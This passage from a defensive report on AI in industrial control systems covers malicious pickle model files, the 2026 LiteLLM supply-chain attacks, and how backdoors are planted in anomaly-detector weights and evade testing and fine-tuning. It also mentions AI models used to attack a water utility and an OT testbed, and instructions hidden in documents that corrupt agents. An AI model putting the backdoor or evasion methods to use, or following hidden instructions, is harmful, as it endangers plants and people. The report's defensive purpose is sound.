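Parts of the product may also go untested because each company assumes that another is responsible. The vendor may test the box's electronics but trust the software firm's model without testing it, while the integrator assumes that the vendor tested both. CISA and its partners therefore advise operators to define the roles of the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and the integrator.

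### Model files that run code when loaded

Opening a saved model can run harmful code, even though the model itself is only numbers and a description of how to combine them. Many Python programs save models with pickle, a general format for storing program objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. They run when the file is opened, before the model makes any predictions. Python's documentation warns users to open only pickle files they trust.

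Malicious code in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever opens the file. On an engineer's workstation, those permissions may include access to the historian. The model can still work perfectly afterwards, so testing its predictions would not reveal that the code had run.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. Safetensors stores only the numbers with their names and dimensions. ONNX describes the network as a series of standard operations, such as multiplications, which the plant's own software carries out. These formats prevent the simplest attack, but some downloaded models also need a script from their developer, and running that script brings back much of the risk. If a supplier offers only a pickle file, the plant can convert it on an isolated computer and take only the converted file into OT.

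Conversion leaves the weights essentially the same. If they contain a backdoor, so does the converted file.

### Tampered libraries and update channels

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. It is an open-source library and gateway through which developers send requests to many different language models.

On 24 March, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they probably got in through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. The altered versions searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys for logging in to other machines, then sent what they found to an outside server. The attackers had bypassed the official release process, so the public source code remained clean.

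LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital (2026) gives times almost three hours apart, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the library before 16:00 UTC that day to check, so users have good reason to assume the longer exposure.

Luck played a large part in the malware's discovery. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware start endless copies of a process, which crashed the machines it was meant to search quietly. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed available for longer.

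LiteLLM then tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed container images (ready-to-run packages of a program and everything it needs) and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. Attackers still got a malicious version published on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. The attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and obtain three engineers' access tokens.

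Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used one of the three accounts to change the release process and start it, another to approve the release, and the third to delete the records. Requiring a second person's approval gave no protection once one attacker could act as both people. The altered process built the package from a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen.

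| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered products | Two versions on PyPI | One version on PyPI and its container images |
| Way in | Probably stolen publishing credentials | An unrevoked key, then three engineers' tokens |
| Time available | 40 minutes or 3 hours, depending on the account | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as container images |
| Official source code | Clean | Clean |
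| Plants named as affected | None | None |

Even the short exposure in October led to about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz that Martin cites. The attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the upload.

Between these two attacks, on 11 May, someone published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One was the official package for using the French company Mistral AI's models. Another LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malware in this package ran as soon as a program loaded it.

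There is little evidence of harm to industry. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked data stolen in March to 2,488 corporate domains, including Samsung's, but a company's domain in a stolen archive doesn't show that anyone reached its factories. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) mentions a risk to "critical industries" without naming any, and that wording is weak evidence because it comes from an AI-generated summary.

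Such an attack could harm a plant even if the library is not installed in its OT network, because a developer's computer on the business network may hold the password to a copy of the historian or the key to a machine that connects to the plant. The malware in these cases stole credentials rather than changing models, but code running with the same access as an industrial program could also replace that program's model file or alarm threshold.

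### Why tests miss a backdoor in the weights

Comparing code with a clean copy can reveal tampering. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to find because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the other weights.

A very small alarm model shows how it works. Let *d* be the mismatch between a tank's level and its flows. Let *t* be 1 when the reported pump and valve states match a pattern that the attacker has chosen, and 0 otherwise. The model computes the score

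s = 2d − 3t

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds 0.5. An attack on the tank with a mismatch of 0.6 gives a score of 1.2 and an alarm. If the attacker also reports the chosen pattern, the score falls to −1.8 and there is no alarm.

An untampered model would be s = 2d. On any record without the pattern, *t* is 0 and both models give the same score, so testing on more such records can't distinguish them. Testing on recorded attacks can't either, unless one of them includes the pattern. An engineer could see the suspicious term in this formula, but in a neural network the same effect may be spread over thousands of weights.

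Fine-tuning can leave the backdoor in place for the same reason. Training changes a weight in proportion to the error *e* and to the input that the weight multiplies. With a step size of η, the change to the weight of *t* is

−η × e × t

If *t* is 0 throughout the new data, the change is always zero, so the weight stays at −3 however long the software firm trains the model and however accurate the model becomes on pumps. The backdoor can also survive if it is in layers that the firm keeps fixed to save computing time.

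In real networks, though, the trigger usually shares weights with ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor by accident. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. If each step removed one part in 100,000, the weight of −3 in the example would still be about −2.7 after 10,000 steps, and the attack would raise an alarm again only after about 145,000 steps. Fine-tuning is much more likely to remove a backdoor if the new data pair the trigger with correct answers, but that usually requires knowing the trigger.

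### A backdoor in a water-network detector

In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in an autoencoder used to detect attacks on BATADAL, the simulated water network. The attacker, who could be an insider or the vendor that trains the detector, can add or change training records. During a later physical attack, the attacker changes some of the data that the SCADA system sends to the detector.

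The trigger was a combination of equipment states. The detector monitors twelve pumps and valves, each reported as 0 or 1, and 4,008 of the 4,096 possible combinations never occur in the normal training data. The researchers paired one of these missing combinations with ordinary sensor readings and added the resulting records to the training data, so the detector learned to treat that combination as normal. During an attack, they reported the same combination and left the abnormal sensor readings unchanged.

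Unlike poisoning without a trigger, this backdoor doesn't require the attacker to predict the readings that the later attack will produce. It is therefore useful to a supplier who doesn't yet know how anyone will attack the plant.

The researchers tried five designs, with the trigger in 2 to 20 percent of the training data. In its best result, the design that used unusual sensor values lowered recall from 0.999 to 0.718 on a separate test set. The researchers then concentrated on equipment states. The table shows the results of the other four designs on the 14 BATADAL attacks.

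| Design | How the trigger enters the training data | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | | 0.58 |
| Standard | Added copies of normal records, with a random unused combination | 0.45 |
| Improved standard | Existing records changed in place, with a random unused combination | 0.48 |
| Combined | Existing records changed in place, with a combination selected by earlier evasion methods | 0.19 |
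| Constrained | Existing records changed in place, using only the equipment on one PLC | 0.52 |

The best design therefore lowered average recall by 0.39. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 0.477, which matches the separate test set, where recall fell from 0.999 to an average of 0.522. Another version of the abstract by Walita and colleagues, on their institute's website, reports the 0.39 drop as a drop in accuracy. Accuracy equals recall when every record in the test comes from an attack.

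The average recall of 0.19 combines very different results. The combined design lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.07 on one attack and from 0.34 to zero on another, but on two others recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83. These small drops don't fit the paper's conclusion that the backdoor transfers universally. The figures are also the best the researchers observed from the attacker's point of view. On the separate test set, the combined design's best run had a recall of 0.303, but repeating the training with ten random seeds gave values between 0.443 and 0.552, so a real attacker would probably do somewhat worse than 0.19.

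The next table shows how the detector performed on ordinary test data, without the trigger.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.936 | 0.896 | 0.597 |
| Combined backdoor | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.465 |

An accuracy of 0.919 would give a customer little reason for concern. About 87 percent of the test records are normal, so accuracy mostly measures how well the detector handles normal operation. Recall fell by 0.13, meaning the detector missed more than a fifth of the attack records it would otherwise have caught. To notice this, the customer would need both recorded attacks and a clean detector for comparison, and most plants have neither.

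The combined design requires control of all twelve reported states, which come from three PLCs, at run time. An attacker with less access gains little from it. The constrained backdoor, which used three or four equipment states, lowered recall by only 0.06. Erba and colleagues' black-box attacker lowered it by 0.11 by falsifying four variables, without altering the training data. The test data may differ between the studies, but the comparison suggests that tampering with the training isn't worthwhile for someone who can falsify so few values. One advantage of the backdoor is that it needs no calculation during the attack.

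A simple check would stop this type of trigger. Only 88 of the 4,096 combinations occur in the original training data, so the plant could store those 88 and raise an alarm at any other. The list has to come from the plant's own verified records, because a backdoored training file contains the trigger. Unusual maintenance work would cause some false alarms. An attacker could evade the check by using one of the 88 combinations as the trigger, but Walita and colleagues avoided these because the detector might confuse triggered records with ordinary ones.

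### Models for general sensor data and PLC code

The same principle applies to larger downloaded models, but that experiment used a small autoencoder, so it gives little evidence of how well the principle would work on them.

A time-series foundation model learns from recordings in many fields, and a plant can use it for forecasting or anomaly detection with little or no further training. An attacker who plants a backdoor before publication does not know which pumps the model will monitor, so a trigger made of particular equipment states would not work. A short, distinctive shape in a signal would suit any sensor as a trigger, and could survive the rescaling that such models commonly apply to their inputs. But sensor noise might blur the shape, and the attacker would still have to falsify the reading at the right moment. A plant that does not fine-tune the model on its own data also misses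 a chance to weaken the backdoor.

In a language model that writes PLC programs, the trigger could be a phrase in the engineer's request, such as the name of a type of equipment. The model might then leave out an interlock, a condition that prevents a dangerous action such as starting a pump against a closed valve. Checking a hundred programs written by the model would not reveal this if none of the requests contained the phrase.

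But the defender has an advantage here, because the model's output is a program that people can inspect before it runs. An engineer can simulate the closed valve and see whether the pump starts, without knowing the trigger. A model without a backdoor can also omit an interlock, so the plant needs this test anyway. The danger is greatest when the same model writes both the program and the test cases, since it could omit the closed-valve case from both.

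### Signatures, source code and waiting

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. This makes it harder to pass off an image built outside the official release process as genuine, provided users check the signature and the attacker doesn't have the key.

In October the signature gave no protection because LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Checking the signature would only have confirmed that the version came from LiteLLM. The company has since stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves one less secret to steal, but this would probably not stop an attacker who controls the release process.

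A model's signature has the same limit even when nobody breaks in. If a vendor unknowingly trains a detector on poisoned data and signs the model, the signature is valid even though the detector contains a backdoor.

Comparing the package with its public source code would have been more useful in both attacks, because the official source remained clean. LiteLLM made this comparison after March for twenty earlier PyPI releases. A model has no comparable source from which a buyer can easily rebuild the weights. The buyer would need the same data, settings and random numbers, and if the data were poisoned, the rebuilt model would also have the backdoor.

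Plants can also lower their risk by waiting before they install new releases. A computer that installed the newest PyPI version once a day, at a random time, had about a 7 percent chance of getting the malicious October release. One that waited a week after each release would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. But security fixes would also arrive a week late, so urgent ones need an exception.

Waiting works only if the plant also fixes the exact version it uses, preferably by a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. LiteLLM's official container image escaped the March attack because it used fixed versions of its components. In October, for over two and a half hours, users who asked for the "latest" image got the malicious one. Waiting a week does little against a backdoor in the weights, because users see no crashes or stolen passwords that would lead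 them to warn others.

### Bills of materials for AI

When a malicious package is reported, a plant first has to find out whether any of its systems contain it. That can be difficult, because the package may be inside a vendor's product or have arrived as a component of another library. A software bill of materials lists these components, so staff can search for the package's name and version instead of asking every supplier.

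For an AI product, the software bill of materials (SBOM) also has to cover models and datasets. In December 2025, CISA and its partners still considered the minimum contents to be the same for AI and other software, but pointed to possible additions in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) developed that idea into minimum elements for AI, published on 12 May 2026. These add to the general elements for software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated in July.

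Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of information in the G7 guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI, including one about the SBOM itself and one about the AI system as a whole. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, written for water utilities, says an SBOM can show which outside services a system depends on and which datasets or models may contain sensitive information. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the G7 guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) says it is expected to change as the technology develops.

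For the pump monitor, a good list would include the vibration dataset, the pre-trained model and its version, and every library. If researchers found a backdoor in that model, the plant would know within minutes that it was affected. But the list can't reveal the backdoor itself. A poisoned dataset has the same name as a clean one, and a checksum taken after the tampering only shows that the plant received the tampered file. The list is also only as complete as the supplier makes it, so an entry such as "proprietary model" gives the plant nothing to search for.

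### Backdoor scanning and isolated tests

Walita and colleagues discuss several ways to find or remove a backdoor but tested none of them on their detector. One is to remove the neurons least active on clean data, some of which may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tune the rest. They expect this to damage an autoencoder because its narrow inner layers need most of their neurons to reconstruct the data.

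They consider another method, activation clustering, more suitable. It runs the training records through the model, measures how strongly each neuron responds, and uses those responses to sort the records into two groups. Poisoned records may end up in a group of their own. The method requires the training file, which a vendor may not want to share, and records from a rare but legitimate operating state could also form a separate group.

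A third method copies the part of an input that most influences the model's answer into another input whose correct answer is known. If the answer changes, that part may be a trigger. Walita and colleagues think this could identify their equipment states, but it would mean running a second detector to protect the first. They also cite a review by Gao and colleagues, which found that no defence works against every type of backdoor.

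Engineers at a small plant could use a similar idea to test a detector before accepting it. They would insert each of the 4,096 combinations of equipment states into 1,000 records of known attacks and look for a combination that silences the alarm. This takes about 4.1 million calculations, which an ordinary computer can probably handle if the detector is a small autoencoder. A plant with 40 pumps and valves has about a trillion combinations. The test also cannot cover triggers in continuous sensor values, because they cannot all be listed, so passing it would rule out only triggers made of equipment states.

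Isolated testing is better suited to malicious code. The plant runs the new product on a computer with no route to the OT network, gives it fake passwords, and records which files it opens and which connections it attempts. The LiteLLM malware would probably have stood out because it searched for cloud keys, which an industrial anomaly detector does not need to do. Malware can stay inactive until the test is over, so the plant should keep restricting the product's connections once it is in service.

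CISA and its partners also recommend trying AI systems on test equipment before installing them in production. Before accepting an update, the plant can run the same attacks through the old and new models, as it would after retraining, and ask the vendor to explain any large differences. The test cases should come from the plant rather than the vendor, because an attacker who controls the vendor's systems could supply cases that avoid the trigger.

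## From a deceived model to physical damage

A detector that misses an attack does not cause physical damage by itself. For damage to occur, something must also push the process out of its safe range, and the equipment and people that could stop it must fail or act too late. How much has to go wrong depends first on what the model is allowed to do.

### Models that advise, warn or control

A model that only gives advice can do harm only if a person follows it. CISA and its partners suggest reviewing the recommendations of such passive systems through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. That check weakens if the model is usually right. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may overlook safety problems it misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

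If an attacker suppresses an alarm, the plant loses a warning but no equipment moves. A false alarm can lead an operator to stop a healthy process. If the alarm triggers a shutdown automatically, the model is in effect controlling the plant.

A model that changes setpoints, the target values for quantities such as level or pressure, does so without human approval. CISA and its partners advise caution with such models because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

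It is unclear how many plants have given models this power. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 37 percent of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). Among AI deployments already in operation, 26 percent could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents didn't know whether another 26 percent could do so, so the true share could be anywhere from 26 to 52 percent. SANS presented the results jointly with the security vendor OPSWAT, which has a commercial interest in such findings.

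Some newer designs let an AI agent choose the controller's gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to a deviation. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) points out that a corrupted gain changes the plant's behaviour without any false sensor reading or forged command. For example, if a controller halves any deviation at each step while a steady disturbance adds 1 unit, the deviation settles at 2 units. If a manipulated gain makes the controller remove only 2 percent at each step, the same disturbance produces a deviation that settles at 50 units. Both controllers are stable, and checking the setpoint would not reveal the manipulation.

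### What can interrupt the chain

**Control logic** in the PLC can contain interlocks that reject a dangerous command. When the consulting firm Booz Allen had AI models attack an isolated factory testbed, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The AI models often found another route, however, so local logic may only delay a persistent intruder. A deceived process model would not search for another route, so the interlock would block its command.

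**Fixed limits** reject a setpoint outside an allowed range or restrict how fast it can change. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends checking AI-generated setpoints against equipment specifications, just as control systems already check operators' entries. Limits don't catch a setpoint that is within the range but wrong for current conditions.

**A safety instrumented system** is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It normally has its own sensor, logic, and valve or breaker. Its rule doesn't come from plant data, so poisoning the data can't change it. But it covers only the hazards its designers foresaw, and it protects people and equipment by stopping production. An attacker who wants an outage may therefore try to trigger it, as in the poisoning experiments on the simulated chemical plant.

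**Mechanical relief devices** include overflow pipes and spring-loaded valves that open at a certain pressure. They have no software to attack, but each responds to only one quantity. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes ZionSiphon, unfinished malware aimed at Israeli water plants that could have raised both chlorine and pressure if completed. A relief valve would have responded to the pressure but not to the excess chlorine.

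**Operators** can notice a smell, a noise or a wet floor that no sensor measures. CISA and its partners recommend training them to use such signs to check AI output. Operators are slower than any of the automatic barriers, and if they can see the process only on a screen, they depend on the data sent to it.

### Barriers that fail together

Engineers use several barriers because they are unlikely to all fail at once, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose the PLC's limit, an alarm on the operator's screen and an anomaly detector each miss a dangerous tank level one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if all three read the same level sensor, an attacker defeats them together by making it report a low level that fits the flow readings. A float switch with its own cable is unaffected by this attack. If it fails one time in a hundred,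 the chance of an overflow during the attack is also one in a hundred. Multiplying all four failure rates would give one in 100,000.

Barriers can also share an assumption. Suppose an engineer uses a digital twin to work out how fast a tank can fill, then places the float switch low enough that a valve that takes two minutes to close can stop the flow before the tank overflows. If the twin gives 5 centimetres a minute, the level should rise by at most 10 centimetres while the valve closes. If the tank really fills at 25 centimetres a minute, the level can rise by up to 50. The tank may then overflow even though the switch works perfectly, because the engineer used the twin's wrong fill rate to place it.

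Sabotage software has exploited such checks before. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a tool from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation programs. SecurityWeek explains that it spread through the local network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine there would get the same wrong answer. The targeted programs did not use machine learning, but a second copy of a poisoned model would likewise repeat the wrong prediction.

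### One tank and three wrong outputs

In a hypothetical tank 4 metres high, the level rises 5 centimetres a minute when the inlet is open and the outlet pump is off. The PLC normally closes the inlet at 3 metres. An alarm sounds on the operator's screen at 3.2 metres, and at 3.6 metres a float switch closes a second inlet valve through the safety instrumented system. If nothing stops the rise, the level goes from 3 metres to the alarm point in 4 minutes, the float switch in 12 and the rim in 20.

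In a **missed alarm**, an intruder puts the inlet valve in manual mode and holds it open, then sends normal readings to the control room, so neither the anomaly detector nor the screen alarm reacts. A working detector might have raised an alarm within a minute or two, leaving an operator time to walk to the tank and close a hand valve. Without that warning, the float switch is the only remaining protection.

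A **wrong maintenance forecast** leads to damage much more slowly. The outlet pump's bearing will last another 30 days, but a poisoned model predicts 120. Technicians have a month to hear the bearing wearing out or measure its vibration. If they miss the fault, the pump stops. The PLC closes the inlet at 3 metres, so the tank doesn't overflow, but the plant loses a pump and some production.

The forecast becomes more dangerous if the same model decides how often to test the float switch. For a device that fails without showing it, the average chance that it won't work when needed is about

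λT / 2

where λ is the number of such failures per year and T is the time between tests in years. With λ at 0.02 and a test every year, the chance is 1 percent. If the model recommends a test every five years, it rises to 5 percent. Nothing in the plant looks different until the day someone needs the switch.

A learned optimiser sends the PLC a **wrong setpoint**, telling it to close the inlet at 4.2 metres, above the rim, instead of at 3 metres. The attacker doesn't have to touch the valve or the level sensor. A PLC with a maximum setpoint of 3.1 metres rejects the value. Without that limit, the PLC keeps the inlet open, but the level readings are still correct, so the screen alarm sounds after 4 minutes and the float switch acts after 12. If the PLC lets the setpoint rise by only 5 centimetres an hour, the water takes 12 hours to reach the float switch, long enough for the next shift to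 notice.

| Wrong output | What else has to go wrong before an overflow | Time from first effect to the float switch |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | Someone holds the inlet open, and the float switch fails | 12 minutes |
| Wrong maintenance forecast | The pump fails, the PLC leaves the inlet open, nobody answers the screen alarm, and the float switch fails | About 30 days |
| Wrong setpoint | The PLC accepts it, nobody answers the screen alarm, and the float switch fails | 12 minutes, or 12 hours with a rate limit |

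The setpoint is the only one of these outputs that starts the rise by itself. It is also the easiest to stop, because the PLC can check a setpoint against a limit but does not detect a missing alarm. An attacker could still wear out the pump and valve by moving the setpoint between 1 and 3.1 metres all day, staying within the limits and triggering nothing in the table.

### Attacks spread over several decisions

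An attacker who can't cause the harmful action directly may be able to lead the system towards it. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, preprint, November 2026) offers a way to calculate how. It treats the system as a state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In each state, certain learned models decide the next action. The attacker knows the whole state machine but little about the models, so each attempt to deceive them works only with probability α.

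Let *p* be the probability that the system would choose the attacker's preferred action without interference. The probability that it takes that action under attack is

α + (1 − α) × p

The attacker then looks for a policy, a rule that gives the best deception to attempt in each state. Reaching the target state earns a discounted reward, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, arriving after two steps is worth 0.81 and after five steps 0.59, so the attacker prefers to be quick but has no fixed deadline. The attacker can find the best policy with standard methods for Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices with uncertain outcomes.

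The worked example is a simplified self-driving car with six states: stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, decelerating, passing and parking. The attacker wants it to stop. If the car usually slows down for obstacles, the attacker only needs to make its camera detect a minor one. If it usually drives around them, the attacker has to do something harder, such as faking a blockage across several lanes.

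The main theoretical point is that the attacker's best current deception depends on weaknesses that matter only later. Suppose the car stops by itself with probability 0.25 from either decelerating or parking, and the attacker can force a stop with probability 0.2 from decelerating and 0.6 from parking. The formula gives 0.4 for decelerating and 0.7 for parking. If both states are equally easy to reach, the attacker should lead the car towards parking, even though the models the car uses to keep its lane have nothing to do with parking. The paper's text mistakenly has the attacker favouring the state where α is smaller, which contradicts its own formula.

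Choi and colleagues obtained these results without simulating a physical system, running an experiment or attacking a trained model, and the probabilities are assumptions that the user supplies. They describe the paper as work in progress, report no numerical results and plan to release their software after publication. They also assume that the attacker faces no penalty for a failed attempt and that a failed deception never produces a third, unintended action, although either a failed attempt or an unintended action could set off an alarm in a plant.

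The method might suit batch production, where a vessel moves through filling, heating, holding and draining. If learned models determine when each stage is finished, hardening only the last stage's model could leave attackers an easier route through the earlier ones. Choi and colleagues ask whether designers could make the state machine more robust. In batch production, for example, it could keep the vessel in the holding stage until a separate thermometer confirms the temperature.

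### The public record

No confirmed attack on a machine-learning model in a working plant appears to be public. Attacks with physical effects are uncommon. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Those that investigators have described in detail in 2026 used conventional means.

At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched two refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The case is one of about forty in security company Kaspersky's review of the second quarter of 2026, and Help Net Security reports that most of the others involved phishing, backdoors in ordinary software and ransomware. Attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing pressure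 loss and flooding, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these disruptions to AI.

Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* summarises a US government advisory from April 2026 on Iranian-affiliated groups that tampered with PLC project files and altered the information on operators' screens. The advisory reported disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

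Stuxnet is the best-known case of deceived monitoring, although there was no learned model to attack. Its earlier variant recorded 21 seconds of normal values from the centrifuges' control system and replayed them in a loop while it put stress on the rotors, according to MacSurfer's summary of work by Ralph Langner, who analysed the malware. The false values misled engineers and ordinary alarm software. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that defenders who responded by recommending air gaps, antivirus software and patches failed to understand how the attack worked.

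Other attackers have used AI as a tool instead of targeting it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. At a water utility serving Monterrey, Claude identified a server that linked the business network to industrial equipment and tried many passwords on it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attempt failed and that there was no further sign of a breach of the OT network. Dragos also says it hasn't observed autonomous AI disrupting industrial systems in real intrusions. The Booz Allen models reached all eight of their attack goals, including moving a robotic arm, but they did so in a laboratory, with a person approving any physical action.

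The absence of recorded cases is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a poisoned detector may be mistaken for a poor one. Investigators can also lack basic data. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that after an intrusion at a US utility in May 2025, responders couldn't tell whether the attackers had moved towards OT, because nobody had been recording activity on the neighbouring networks. But hidden activity can still come to light much later, as fast16 did after about twenty years.

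Few real attacks are documented outside industry either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning and finds that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues' finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors. Many of the white-box attacks in research rely on these gradient calculations.

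### Whether attackers need to deceive the model

Someone who can falsify a plant's sensors can often damage the plant without attacking a machine-learning model. *Iterative Behavioral Identification for Covert Misappropriation Attacks* (2026) describes an intruder between the plant and its controller who learns from intercepted signals how the two behave together, then steers the process to a new target while hiding the change. The method assumes that the plant behaves linearly near its setpoint, and it does not target a learned model. The intruder at the food producer needed even less, just access to two valves and enough knowledge of refrigeration to choose them.

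Attackers generally prefer simple methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 suspicious samples and found tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching a logo rather than optimised changes. Engineering knowledge seems to be the scarce resource in industrial sabotage, and attackers are collecting it. Dragos found that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops and copying configuration and alarm files. Those files would also help someone build a surrogate model, but they are useful to attackers even without one.

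One reply is that the attacker has to hide from the plant's detector, as in the live test at the WADI testbed. This matters most when the attacker controls only part of the plant, which *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes as far more likely than control of every sensor. An attacker who controls all the readings can usually replay old ones, as Stuxnet did, without studying the detector. Concealment also matters little if the damage happens faster than staff can respond. For example, a working detector won't prevent a tank from overflowing in 20 minutes if the nearest technician is 40 minutes away.

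A stronger reply is that poisoning can delay the damage. Digge and colleagues point out that a poisoned controller destabilises the plant only once engineers put it into service, by which time the intruder may have left. Ordinary malware can wait too, but it has to stay on a computer where someone may find it. Poisoned data leave nothing running, and the engineers install the result themselves. SentinelLABS makes a similar point about fast16, whose small systematic errors could have degraded engineered systems over time. However, the attacker has less control, because they can't correct the poison afterwards and don't know what other checks the engineers will make.

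The objection may not apply to attackers who have reached only a supplier, since they may never get access to the plant's sensors. But the backdoor in the water-network detector worked only when someone reported the trigger during the attack, which requires access to the plant. A supplier could instead choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as very cold weather together with high demand, but then the attacker can't choose the day, and the plant's own test records may happen to include the trigger. An intruder at a supplier who can add code to the product would usually do better with ordinary malware. A backdoor in the weights makes sense mainly where the plant inspects the code carefully but accepts the weights without checking them.

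Even when a model writes setpoints, an intruder who has taken over its connection to the PLC can send a bad setpoint directly, without deceiving the model. Deception is useful to an attacker who can influence the model's inputs but not its outputs. That attacker could be a company that supplies raw material along with its own quality figures, or the author of a document that an AI agent consults before it adjusts a controller. *Stable but Unsafe* lists instructions hidden in such documents among the ways to corrupt an agent, and this method doesn't require falsifying any sensor data.

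## Plant-wide protection and the rules that require it

A plant seldom knows in advance whether an attacker will come through the archive, a sensor or a supplier, but some controls help in all three cases because they restrict where data can travel, who can change a model and what the model's output can do. Most of these controls are older than machine learning. Much of CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with four other US departments and agencies, applies to the computers that train and run models, although it does not discuss AI. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network, and that defenders plan as if an intruder were already there.

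### Sending data out without letting commands in

The simplest way to get plant data to a model in the cloud or on the business network is to give the model a login to the historian, but an intruder who takes over the model's computer then has a path into the plant. With one-way export, the plant sends its data out and accepts no connection back. A data diode enforces this in hardware, so an intruder can't reverse the flow by changing software. One-way export keeps someone at the vendor from reaching the PLCs through the model, but it doesn't stop poisoned data from reaching the model with the rest of the export.

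The main drawback of a diode is lost function. The receiving computer can't request a lost message again, so the training data may have gaps. A model outside the diode also can't send setpoints back, so someone has to read its advice and enter it by hand. An hour's delay hardly matters for a maintenance forecast, but an optimiser that adjusts a boiler every minute has to run inside the OT network. Software updates need another way in, often removable media, which CISA's April guide calls a significant route for attackers in isolated plants.

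CISA and its partners also suggest exporting only the summaries that a model needs. Hourly averages reveal less to a thief, but they hide short events. If a pressure jumps from 5 to 9 bar for 30 seconds, its hourly average rises by only about 0.03 bar.

### An archive that engineers can check

An access log can show which account opened last March's readings, as long as an intruder can't edit it. CISA's April guide therefore recommends sending records of privileged sessions to storage that is outside the OT network and can't control anything inside it.

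An integrity check can show whether anyone has changed the stored readings. Each day the historian calculates a cryptographic checksum from that day's readings and the previous day's checksum, so changing one value from March changes every checksum from that day on. If the plant copies the latest checksum to a computer that the historian can't write to, an engineer can recalculate the chain before training and compare the result. Unlike a signature, the checksum needs no secret key, but neither can detect values that were already false when the historian stored them.

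Corrections become more awkward because technicians who discover that a flow meter read 2 percent high can't overwrite the old values. They have to add a correction, and the training program has to apply it. Somebody also has to read the access log, and many older OT devices record very little.

### Training away from the running plant

If the model in service can't update itself, poisoned readings have no effect on it until someone installs a new version. The plant trains and tests new versions on a separate computer, which leaves time to compare them with a frozen reference model, as described earlier. Using a separate computer also keeps the training software, with its many downloaded libraries, off the OT network.

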